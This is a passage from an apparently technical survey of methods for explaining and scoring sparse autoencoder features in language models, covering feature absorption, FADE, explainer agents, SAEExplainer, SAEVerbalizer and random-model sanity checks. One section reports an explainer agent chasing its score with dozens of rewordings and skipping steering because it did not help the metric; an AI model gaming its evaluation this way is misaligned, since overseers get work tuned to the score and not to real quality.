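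$$\frac{\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and rebuild the same vector alone, with an activation of √2. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, the change frees one of the *k* places for another feature. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the S feature stays silent on "short".

In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption, because the narrower feature absorbs cases that belong to the broader one. The Arabic-script feature that misses the prefix "al-" may be an example. The top examples can't reveal absorption, because they all fit the label and the absorbed words don't appear among them. An accurate label would need a list of exceptions ("words that start with S, except 'short'"), which could become very long in a large dictionary. The label "short" is also incomplete, because that feature's direction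 now includes part of the S concept, and removing the feature removes both.

Better explanations can describe absorption but not prevent it. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to reduce absorption by changing the SAE so that it learns broad and narrow features as a hierarchy.

### Is the description at fault, or the feature?

FADE scores an explanation in four ways and uses the pattern of scores to diagnose the failure.

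- **Clarity** tests whether a language model can use the explanation to write text that activates the feature more strongly than random text does. The score is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.
- **Responsiveness** uses real text from different parts of the activation range. A language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and FADE discards the middle group. The formula is the same as for clarity.
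- **Purity** uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations occur only on the concept. FADE sorts the texts by activation and computes the average precision. For example, if the top three texts are a match, a miss and a match, and there are no other matches, the score is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

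For faithfulness, let *R*₀ be the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and *R*ₘₐₓ the largest share at any other setting. If *R*ₘₐₓ is at least *R*₀, the score is

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If the share rises from 2 to 20 percent, the score is 0.18.

The "belt" explanation has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Texts written about belts rarely activate the feature, but real texts that activate it do mention a belt. This suggests that the feature is fairly coherent but loosely described. Another explanation captures the main concept but has low purity, which Puri and colleagues attribute to the feature having several meanings.

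But low purity may only mean that the explanation left out a second meaning it could easily have included, since FADE would accept an explanation that lists every meaning. A better check is to explain the same features again and see whether the scores change. Puri and colleagues did this for SAEs in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 random features from each, and also scored explanations of the model's neurons.

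| Unit and source of the explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

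New explanations raised the first three scores in both dictionaries, so Neuronpedia's descriptions were part of the problem. But Puri and colleagues had adjusted their prompts after studying FADE's results, which gave their explanations an advantage on this test. The larger dictionary scored lower with both sets of explanations. Puri and colleagues suspect that it divides concepts so finely that each part is hard for the explainer to name.

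The neurons' lead on clarity is surprising, given how poorly they do elsewhere. It is probably due as much to how clarity is measured as to the explanations. An SAE feature has zero activation on almost all random text, and usually also on text written from a slightly wrong explanation. A neuron activates to some degree on nearly all text, and a small but consistent difference from random text is enough for a high score.

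### Writing text from the explanation

Clarity is one of several tests that generate text from an explanation, and some of these tests are much stricter than others. Suppose a feature's highest recorded activation is 80, and a language model writes ten sentences that should activate it. The feature's activation reaches 60, 50, 45, 30, 20, 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0 on these sentences, and the feature does not activate on any of the comparison text.

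| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | Average activation is higher than on unrelated sentences | Pass |
| Clarity | Sentences rank above random text | 0.7 |
| Generative accuracy | Activation is above half the recorded maximum | 0.3 |

The input score is Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input-side test. Clarity is 0.7 because seven of the ten sentences activate the feature at all, and ties count as half in the AUROC.

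These tests are good at catching invented explanations, because text about the wrong concept usually doesn't make the feature fire. They can also catch explanations that are too broad, if the writer happens to choose cases where the feature doesn't fire. But they can't catch explanations that are too narrow. If a feature fires on rivers and lakes, the label "rivers" will pass every time. Optimizing for such a test therefore favors narrow labels over broad ones, even when the narrow ones don't cover everything the feature does.

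### Sampling many explanations

An early way to improve explanations was to write many and keep the best. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released explanations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, treating positive and negative activations separately. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) shows five candidate explanations for one neuron. One, about stability and reliability, had a simulation score of 0.08. Another, about capital letters such as "A" and "B", scored 0.28. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to spelling, which a single attempt could easily have missed.

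Scoring so many candidates with a large general-purpose model was too slow, so the group trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict each token's activation directly from an explanation. They used this simulator to pick the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. They then trained GPT-4o mini on those explanations and used it to sample 25 explanations per neuron. The whole project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

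On 100 neurons, the chosen explanations had an average simulation score of 0.61, against 0.55 for explanations written by one of the researchers. That researcher had scored highest among four annotators and could revise each explanation after seeing its score. This made the comparison demanding, but the explainer had been trained to raise the same score. Using new texts for the final scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Choi and colleagues also scored both sets with a larger model not trained for the task. The chosen explanations still led, by a smaller margin of 0.38 to 0.34, which suggests that their lead didn't depend entirely on quirks of the simulator.

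FADE is a more independent check, and its results are less favourable. Puri and colleagues found that the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Choi and colleagues had warned that their texts were mostly top-activating examples, and that a trained simulator might reward explanations that are less clear to people.

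### Looking for counterexamples

Choosing among explanations helps only if the test can distinguish between them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi therefore look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "belt" feature, a sentence about buying a leather belt would be far more useful than one about the weather. A tree-based explainer then revises the explanation over several rounds. They report that this improved the explanations and that the closer comparisons exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tended to be too broad.

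Searching for counterexamples can also show that a plausible label is wrong. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text. But these features might have been responding only to words characteristic of such text. The researchers inserted tokens to test whether these were enough to activate the features, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. None of the features met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

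### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can combine these steps by proposing an explanation, writing text to test it, measuring the activation and revising. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten top-activating examples and four candidate explanations. GPT-5 writes a test text for each candidate and, based on how strongly the feature fires, accepts, rejects, refines or retests the explanation. It can accept several explanations if the feature has several meanings.

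One feature of Qwen3 4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the feature. The agent concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't", so the experiment corrected a serious mistake in the label. Another example is less convincing. A Gemma feature already had a label about multithreading and locks in code, and the agent added that the feature doesn't respond to ordinary uses of "lock", as in a door lock. Most readers of the original label would already have assumed this.

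Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, with both using GPT-5, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which tests whether the explanation predicts activations on held-out text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy is very close to the test the agent had used to choose its explanations, since it repeatedly wrote text from them and kept the explanations whose text activated the feature. The gain in predictive accuracy is therefore probably a better guide to how much the explanations improved as descriptions of ordinary text.

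Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could look at weak activations, generate matched pairs of sentences, change a feature's strength and score its own drafts. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote the delphi explanations and did all the scoring. Interpretability researchers also wrote explanations for the same 27 features, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
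|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi, in one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The agent did no better than delphi, and the researchers did much worse, but the scoring may be at fault. Delphi's "so far" explanation had a detection score of 97.5 percent, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" got 59 percent. Both explanations cover "so far", so the longer one should have worked at least as well on snippets with that phrase, but the scorer seems to have applied it poorly. The researchers had also written their explanations to meet criteria that detection and fuzzing do not reward, such as covering edge cases and output effects.

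The agent also focused too much on raising its scores. On one feature, it tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings without further investigation to gain two percentage points. It rarely used its steering tool, because evidence about a feature's output didn't improve the scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and delphi.

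At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, this agent would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million for a million features, while single-pass explanations would cost about $9,300 at the rate Andrylie and colleagues paid. Agents therefore make more sense for a few important or difficult features. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports 7.7 percent greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, using one agent to find features associated with a category and another to test explanations of those selected.

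An agent's stopping rule also affects the quality of its explanations. In *From Input to Output*, the instructions for the Claude Code baseline set two requirements for an explanation of a feature's input. The feature must activate in at least 80 percent of the positive tests and stay inactive in at least 80 percent of the boundary cases. The second requirement makes it harder for a broad explanation to pass, but neither would expose one that is too narrow.

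### SAEExplainer: training on activations

Agents use activations to correct one explanation at a time. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, instead used them to train the explainer, which should then write better explanations on the first attempt. Their explainer doesn't read example texts. It is a version of the language model under study, and it receives the feature's direction **v** inside its own activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the researchers change that token's vector **h** to

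$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the original. Training then has five steps:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features.
2. For each of several thousand other features, it writes six candidate explanations.
3. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate. The candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces.
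4. The explainer learns to prefer the candidate with the highest score over a weaker one, using a method called direct preference optimization.
5. The improved explainer writes new candidates, and the researchers repeat the training once.

Suppose the candidate explanations score 80, 74, 60, 20, 5 and 0. The preferred explanation is the one that scores 80. The rejected one is the best of those scoring at least 15 percent lower, in this case the one with 60. The explainer then learns from plausible mistakes instead of obvious ones.

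The table compares results for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 features that the explainer had not seen. The last column comes from a separate test in which three people judged 50 features. They saw an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, and had to choose the one that activated the feature.

| Explanations by | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score | People's correct choices, out of 50 |
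|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 43.7 |

Generative accuracy and the input score both check whether text written from the explanation activates the feature, which is what training rewarded. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but the tasks are still very similar. SAEExplainer also came first on the output score and the human test, which are more independent of its training. However, its lead over GPT-5 on the output score was not quite statistically significant, and its lead over Claude in the human test was only three features out of 50. Guessing would get 25 right, so the gain over the labels it originally learned from is much more substantial.

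The training seems to narrow explanations. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They suggest that choosing the explanation with the highest activation favours specific trigger words over the feature's broader meaning.

Neuronpedia described a feature in Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax related to "web development or programming instructions", but a text about an HTML button did not activate it. SAEExplainer described the same feature as references to the Dart programming language and its "dart:core" library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text based on this explanation reached an activation of 135.5, well above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. The original label was clearly too broad. But the new text packed almost every term from the explanation into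 one sentence, so we can't tell from this result which of them the feature responds to. The high activation may also come partly from this unnatural density.

The other feature is in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had described it as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. SAEExplainer described it as film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence with three such titles, among them "The Dog Hates Mondays", produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0. GPT-5's explanation is better described as far too broad than as a hallucination, the term He et al. use, because "Hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". SAEExplainer's explanation could be too narrow. "My neighbour hates Mondays" would test whether the word has to appear in a title, and "The Dog Loves Mondays" would test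 whether the title has to contain that word.

He and colleagues also checked whether the explainer gives similar labels to features with very different directions. Among the 10 percent of feature pairs with the least similar directions, they measured the share whose explanations ranked in the most similar 10 percent. The share was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's labels, 6.7 percent for Claude's and 3.7 percent for SAEExplainer's. If labels were unrelated to directions, we would expect 10 percent. SAEExplainer has an advantage here because it takes the directions as input, but more distinctive labels are still useful to someone searching a dictionary.

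### SAEVerbalizer: reading the direction

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) also inserts a feature's direction into a language model. The method freezes the layers up to the insertion point and trains the later ones to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels, rather than training on activations. Because those labels vary in quality, a language model first selects the ones that are specific and fit a coherent set of examples.

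Once trained, the explainer needs only the feature's direction. It could propose labels for features too rare to have example texts, although nobody could check those labels against ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues measured how often a language-model judge rated a new explanation as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. For the best explainer, based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 labels, the judge found agreement on 52.3 percent of features that met the training standard and 56.1 percent of those that met a stricter one. Without training, agreement was below 2 percent on both sets. Training on 1,500 labels raised it to 36.4 and 41.3 percent, which was most of the total improvement. Agreement was lower for features in later layers, and much lower for smaller models.

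The explainer was trained to increase its agreement with existing labels, a measure that counts a copied mistake as a success and a better explanation as a failure. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". The most active token in the feature's examples was always "forever", so SAEVerbalizer's label is more precise, yet a judge could reasonably decide that the two disagree. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. They did not test whether text written from the explanations activates the features. The main test sets also left out features without a good existing label, so the results provide little evidence about the features that are hardest to explain.

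Other experiments give some evidence that the explainer's output depends on the direction it is given, and not just on what labels usually look like. When the researchers combined a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee, the explainer produced "love of coffee". This is a selected example, but the explainer also worked on a separately trained dictionary for the same layer, with 64.4 percent agreement at the training standard and 65.9 percent at the stricter one.

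To explain features from another model, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map between the two models' activations. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, explanations of the mapped directions agreed with the existing ones slightly more often than those from an explainer trained on that model (18.2 percent compared with 17.6 at the training standard). For the 4-billion-parameter model, they agreed less often (32.8 percent compared with 37.6). Reusing a large explainer saves the work of collecting new labels, but most of its explanations of these smaller models' features still disagreed with the existing ones.

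### Natural language autoencoders

By 2026, the menu on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page also listed "Natural Language Autoencoders". Despite the name, these explain whole activations rather than individual SAE features. Meng and colleagues group them with methods that train a language model to put an activation from a particular context into words. Such an activation usually contains many features, so a description of it can't serve as a label for any one of them.

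A feature's direction has as many entries as an activation vector, so a model that explains activations can also take it as input. He and colleagues tried this with Activation Oracles, a related method that trains language models to answer questions about activations. On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting explanations had a generative accuracy of 31.2 percent, slightly below Neuronpedia's default labels and far below SAEExplainer. In the human test, people using them made an average of 31.7 correct choices out of 50, about the same as with the default labels. A single feature's direction is unlike the mixtures that such a model learns to describe, which may be why training specifically on features helped so much.

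## Testing scores against random models and random features

A model with random weights has learned nothing about language. If its features get explanation scores as high as those of a trained model's features, a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in an appendix to their 2023 paper, and the random model's features had the higher median score.

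### A model with shuffled weights

To make the random model, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. Each matrix kept the same numbers, so any difference in the results must come from how training had arranged them. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations and had Claude 2 explain and score its features in the usual way.

Many of the shuffled model's features fire on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. The rest fire on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. The trained model also has single-token features, but the shuffled model has more, and they are purer, with some firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. An explanation such as "the token 'file'" is easy to write and almost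 impossible for a scorer to misapply.

Among the other features, those from the trained model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which did about as well as ordinary neurons. This difference doesn't show up in the median, as some invented numbers illustrate.

| | Single-token features | Other features | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 40%, scoring 0.8 | 60%, scoring 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
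| Shuffled model | 60%, scoring 0.9 | 40%, scoring 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.9 |

The shuffled model wins easily on the median and ties on the mean, although its other features are much worse.

Human raters gave some of the shuffled model's features a 0, as they did most neurons, and rated even the better ones below the trained model's features. Part of that gap comes from the rubric, which gives points for promoted tokens that fit the interpretation, because a shuffled model's features promote tokens at random. In the next-token test, where Claude judges which tokens a feature promotes, median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained model's features and 50 percent, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model's.

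Random weights almost guarantee a result no better than guessing, but the test is still useful because SAE training does not make a feature's effect on the output match the text that activates it.

### Random transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on much larger models. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on five versions of the model. (An embedding is the vector with which a model represents a token at its input.)

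| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | New random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

The random weights in the two re-randomized versions had the same mean and variance as the trained matrices they replaced. The SAEs were TopK, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

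In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for using these scores on large models.

The control's activations contain no information about which words are in the text, so no description of the text could predict them. Its low scores show that the pipeline does not give high scores to such activations. Random weights are enough for a high score, as long as each token has the same embedding every time it occurs.

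Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models, and the pattern did not change. They also trained a deliberately poor SAE on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as entries in the activation vector and four active per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its explanation scores were about the same. The scores of another poor SAE, trained on only a million tokens, did fall sharply in later layers.

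Heap and colleagues write that automated scores effectively separated the random and trained models in the 2023 study. That is true of the next-token test, but the main automated score was higher for the shuffled model. Their finding therefore extends the earlier one more than it contradicts it.

### How many different tokens does a feature fire on?

Heap and colleagues did find a measure on which the trained and random models differed. For each feature, they added up its activation on each distinct token in its top examples and computed the entropy of the resulting shares *p*:

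$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features respond to ideas that many words can express. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not show this rise. The control had the highest entropy because its features fire on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is good.

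Entropy is more informative when read alongside the fuzzing score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have explanations that scored worse. This trend was weaker in the trained model, which also had features with both high entropy and high scores. Each of these features fires on many different words that a single explanation covers, and they are the best candidates for something the model has learned.

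One reply to the paper was that single-token features explain the whole result and that Anthropic had already found this in 2023. The examples in the paper's appendix support the first claim. Six features were sampled at random, three from the step-0 model and three from the version with trained embeddings, and each fired on a single token in all three of its strongest examples. The reply also pointed out that SAEs for trained models contain features that track a token's position in the text, and argued that an SAE for a random model would not. This would be another difference that an average score can't reveal.

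Heap and colleagues' claim is compatible with this reply. They say that average explanation scores are not evidence that SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

### Why random networks have describable features

A random network can pass on structure that is already in its input. Let **z** be a long list of numbers, mostly zero, recording which words or concepts are present. Suppose the input vector is **x** = *D***z** + **ε**, where the matrix *D* gives each concept a direction and **ε** is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

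$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The result has the same form, with the same sparse list **z** but new directions, *WD*. An SAE can be trained on it to find these directions, just as it could for the originals.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU and trained SAEs on the output. Sparse reconstruction worked almost as well when the input was Gaussian noise as when it had a sparse structure. A random network may therefore add sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. Sparsity that comes only from the network would help an explainer only if it also corresponded to something in the text.

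The type of data may matter too. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs captured considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If so, even a random language model's features will often correspond to words people can identify.

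### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the SAE random and left the language model as it was. They tested three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and never changes, while training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
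- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so training has little say over when a feature fires.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE using up to 15 top-activating texts per feature. It then used each explanation to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. The score was accuracy, so guessing would give 0.5. On Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.

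The researchers also compared the SAEs on two tests that use no explanations. For probing, they picked the feature that best separated texts with and without a concept and measured how accurately it classified new texts. For causal editing, they transferred feature values from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12. For each fully frozen version, the researchers drew the random vectors in two ways, and the table shows the one with better reconstruction.

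| SAE | Variance explained | Probing (guessing gives 0.5) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which slightly overstates the baselines' performance. The frozen encoder, for example, keeps only about 60 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on the probing test. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is not good evidence of equality. Korznikov and colleagues report no significance tests for the explanation scores.

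### How random are these features?

The soft-frozen SAE has a trained encoder, which helps account for its 0.88. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and that is what an explanation describes. Only the frozen encoder makes the firing pattern random, and its features were much harder to explain.

The soft-frozen directions are not very random either. A direction of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of

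$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

at right angles to it. The model's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise a feature's cosine with a concept's direction from about 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is essentially no chance of a given concept's direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 features. This rules out a close match, but a partial match may be enough for the feature to work.

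They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free component to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so these two tests are insensitive to the exact directions. They do not report explanation scores at the tighter limit.

Thirty percent of the frozen-encoder features still scored above 0.7, which is harder to dismiss. But the language model itself is trained, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found apparent patterns in the top texts for random directions in BERT. A score of 0.7 on a test that uses randomly chosen texts that don't activate the feature is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a special direction.

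Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the true features. The team calls its results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs", and recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same principle when comparing dictionaries from different training runs, reporting every similarity result next to the value for random dictionaries.

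### Are the scores wrong, or only the conclusions people draw from them?

These experiments could mean that explanation scores measure how easily a pattern in text can be described, and so can't validate an SAE. The evidence is strong for average scores, on which random transformers matched trained ones and the deliberately poor SAE for Pythia-1B matched a good one.

Individual scores are more useful than this suggests. In 2023, trained models did better once the researchers excluded single-token features, and only the trained Pythia-6.9B had well-explained features that fire on many different tokens. A fairer test of an SAE would compare its features with features of similar entropy from a random model. If the trained model's features still scored higher, we could rule out that the explainer had simply found a common word.

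A reader can also accept all the results and keep the labels. If a feature in a random model fires on "papers" and nothing else, the label "the word 'papers'" is correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network performs a simple computation that preserves the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe that computation faithfully. Someone who wants to find texts containing "papers" can use the feature regardless of where it came from.

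Some random features have poor labels even when their average score is close to the trained model's. One feature in a re-randomized model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label is about nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Another fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", and its label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". In both cases the explainer missed a pattern that a reader can see in three examples. It could be just as vague about the trained model, where it described one feature as various kinds of punctuation and grammatical elements, so the labels for both models need checking one by one.

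A label that correctly describes activating text can still mislead people about the model. When researchers say that a model "has a feature for" deception or medical advice, they usually mean that it learned the concept and uses it. The next-token test provides evidence about that claim, and the shuffled model failed the test. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores, which also measure effects on the output, separated real features from those of a random SAE. Such tests are better evidence of what a model has learned than a slightly higher fuzzing score.

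### Finding the intruder

All the explanation scores above depend on the explainer as well as the feature. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the explainer and count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if no one can put the difference into words.

In their intruder test, a judge sees five snippets of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at similar strengths and have the activating tokens marked. The other, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens marked. The judge has to pick the intruder, so random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

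The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent on the strongest activations. Random guesses would be right 20 percent of the time, so if they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in (0.64 − 0.2)/0.8, or 55 percent, of cases. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven.

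Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' scores. Claude mostly scored lower than the researchers, so it was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. The choice of judge still matters. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 percent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones. On 40 features that both researchers judged, their scores had a correlation of 0.87, though each researcher saw only three to five sets of snippets per feature.

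Paulo and Belrose also developed a cheaper test, example embedding, which replaces the judge with a small model that turns snippets into vectors. For a new activating snippet **q**, they compute how much closer it is to *N* other activating snippets **e**⁺ than to *N* silent ones **e**⁻:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i^{+}) - \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i^{-})\Big]$$

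Paulo and Belrose (2025) do the reverse for a new silent snippet and convert the results to an AUROC. In the preprint of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, this score agreed poorly with human scores, with a correlation of 0.48 on 56 features. They suspected that a standard embedding model does not correctly process the marks around the firing tokens. For the final version, they trained a larger embedding model on about 300 features that had scored well on fuzzing and detection. The table shows how closely each method then agreed with the human intruder scores.

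| Method | Uses an explanation? | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, after extra training | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, judged by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, without extra training | No | 0.42 |

With about 100 features, the differences among the top three methods could easily be due to chance. Fuzzing therefore predicts human performance about as well as the methods that skip the explanation. Either the explanations preserve most of what makes a feature recognisable, or fuzzing depends less on the explanation than we would expect from its design. Detection may have done worse because it doesn't mark the firing tokens, which the human judges could see.

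### What the intruder test can settle

As with Anthropic's contrastive and sort tests, a badly worded label can't cause a failure in the intruder test. If judges easily find the intruder but the feature's explanation scores poorly, the explainer probably missed something, and another attempt at the explanation is worthwhile. Comparing the two results therefore helps people decide which of a dictionary's poor labels to rewrite.

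The test can also show whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. Paulo and Belrose ran a version where all five snippets activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. If the feature only detected one concept, the snippets would look alike and accuracy would stay near chance, which is 20 percent. If its activation measured the degree of something, it should be as easy to spot one strongly activating snippet among weak ones as one weakly activating snippet among strong ones.

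Neither happened in general. Llama 3.1 70B picked out one of the weakest snippets from a set with four of the strongest in 51 percent of trials, but it picked out a strong snippet from a set with four weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that weak snippets vary more, so the strong one looks like the most typical of the five. Dashboard readers should therefore be wary of treating weak activations as milder cases of whatever the strong ones show.

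Picking one snippet out of five is much easier than predicting activations in ordinary text. Paulo and Belrose mention that their earlier attempts to replace a model's real activations with predicted ones had mostly negative results. The activating snippets also come from text where the feature is known to fire, so the test can't show whether the feature misses other examples of the concept.

Removing the explanation doesn't solve the problem of random models either. For a random model's "papers" feature, the judge would see four snippets with "papers" marked and one with another word marked, and would rarely be wrong. Paulo and Belrose report no results for random models, but we should expect single-token features to pass their test as easily as they pass fuzzing.

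## Whether scores are stable and depend on the explanation

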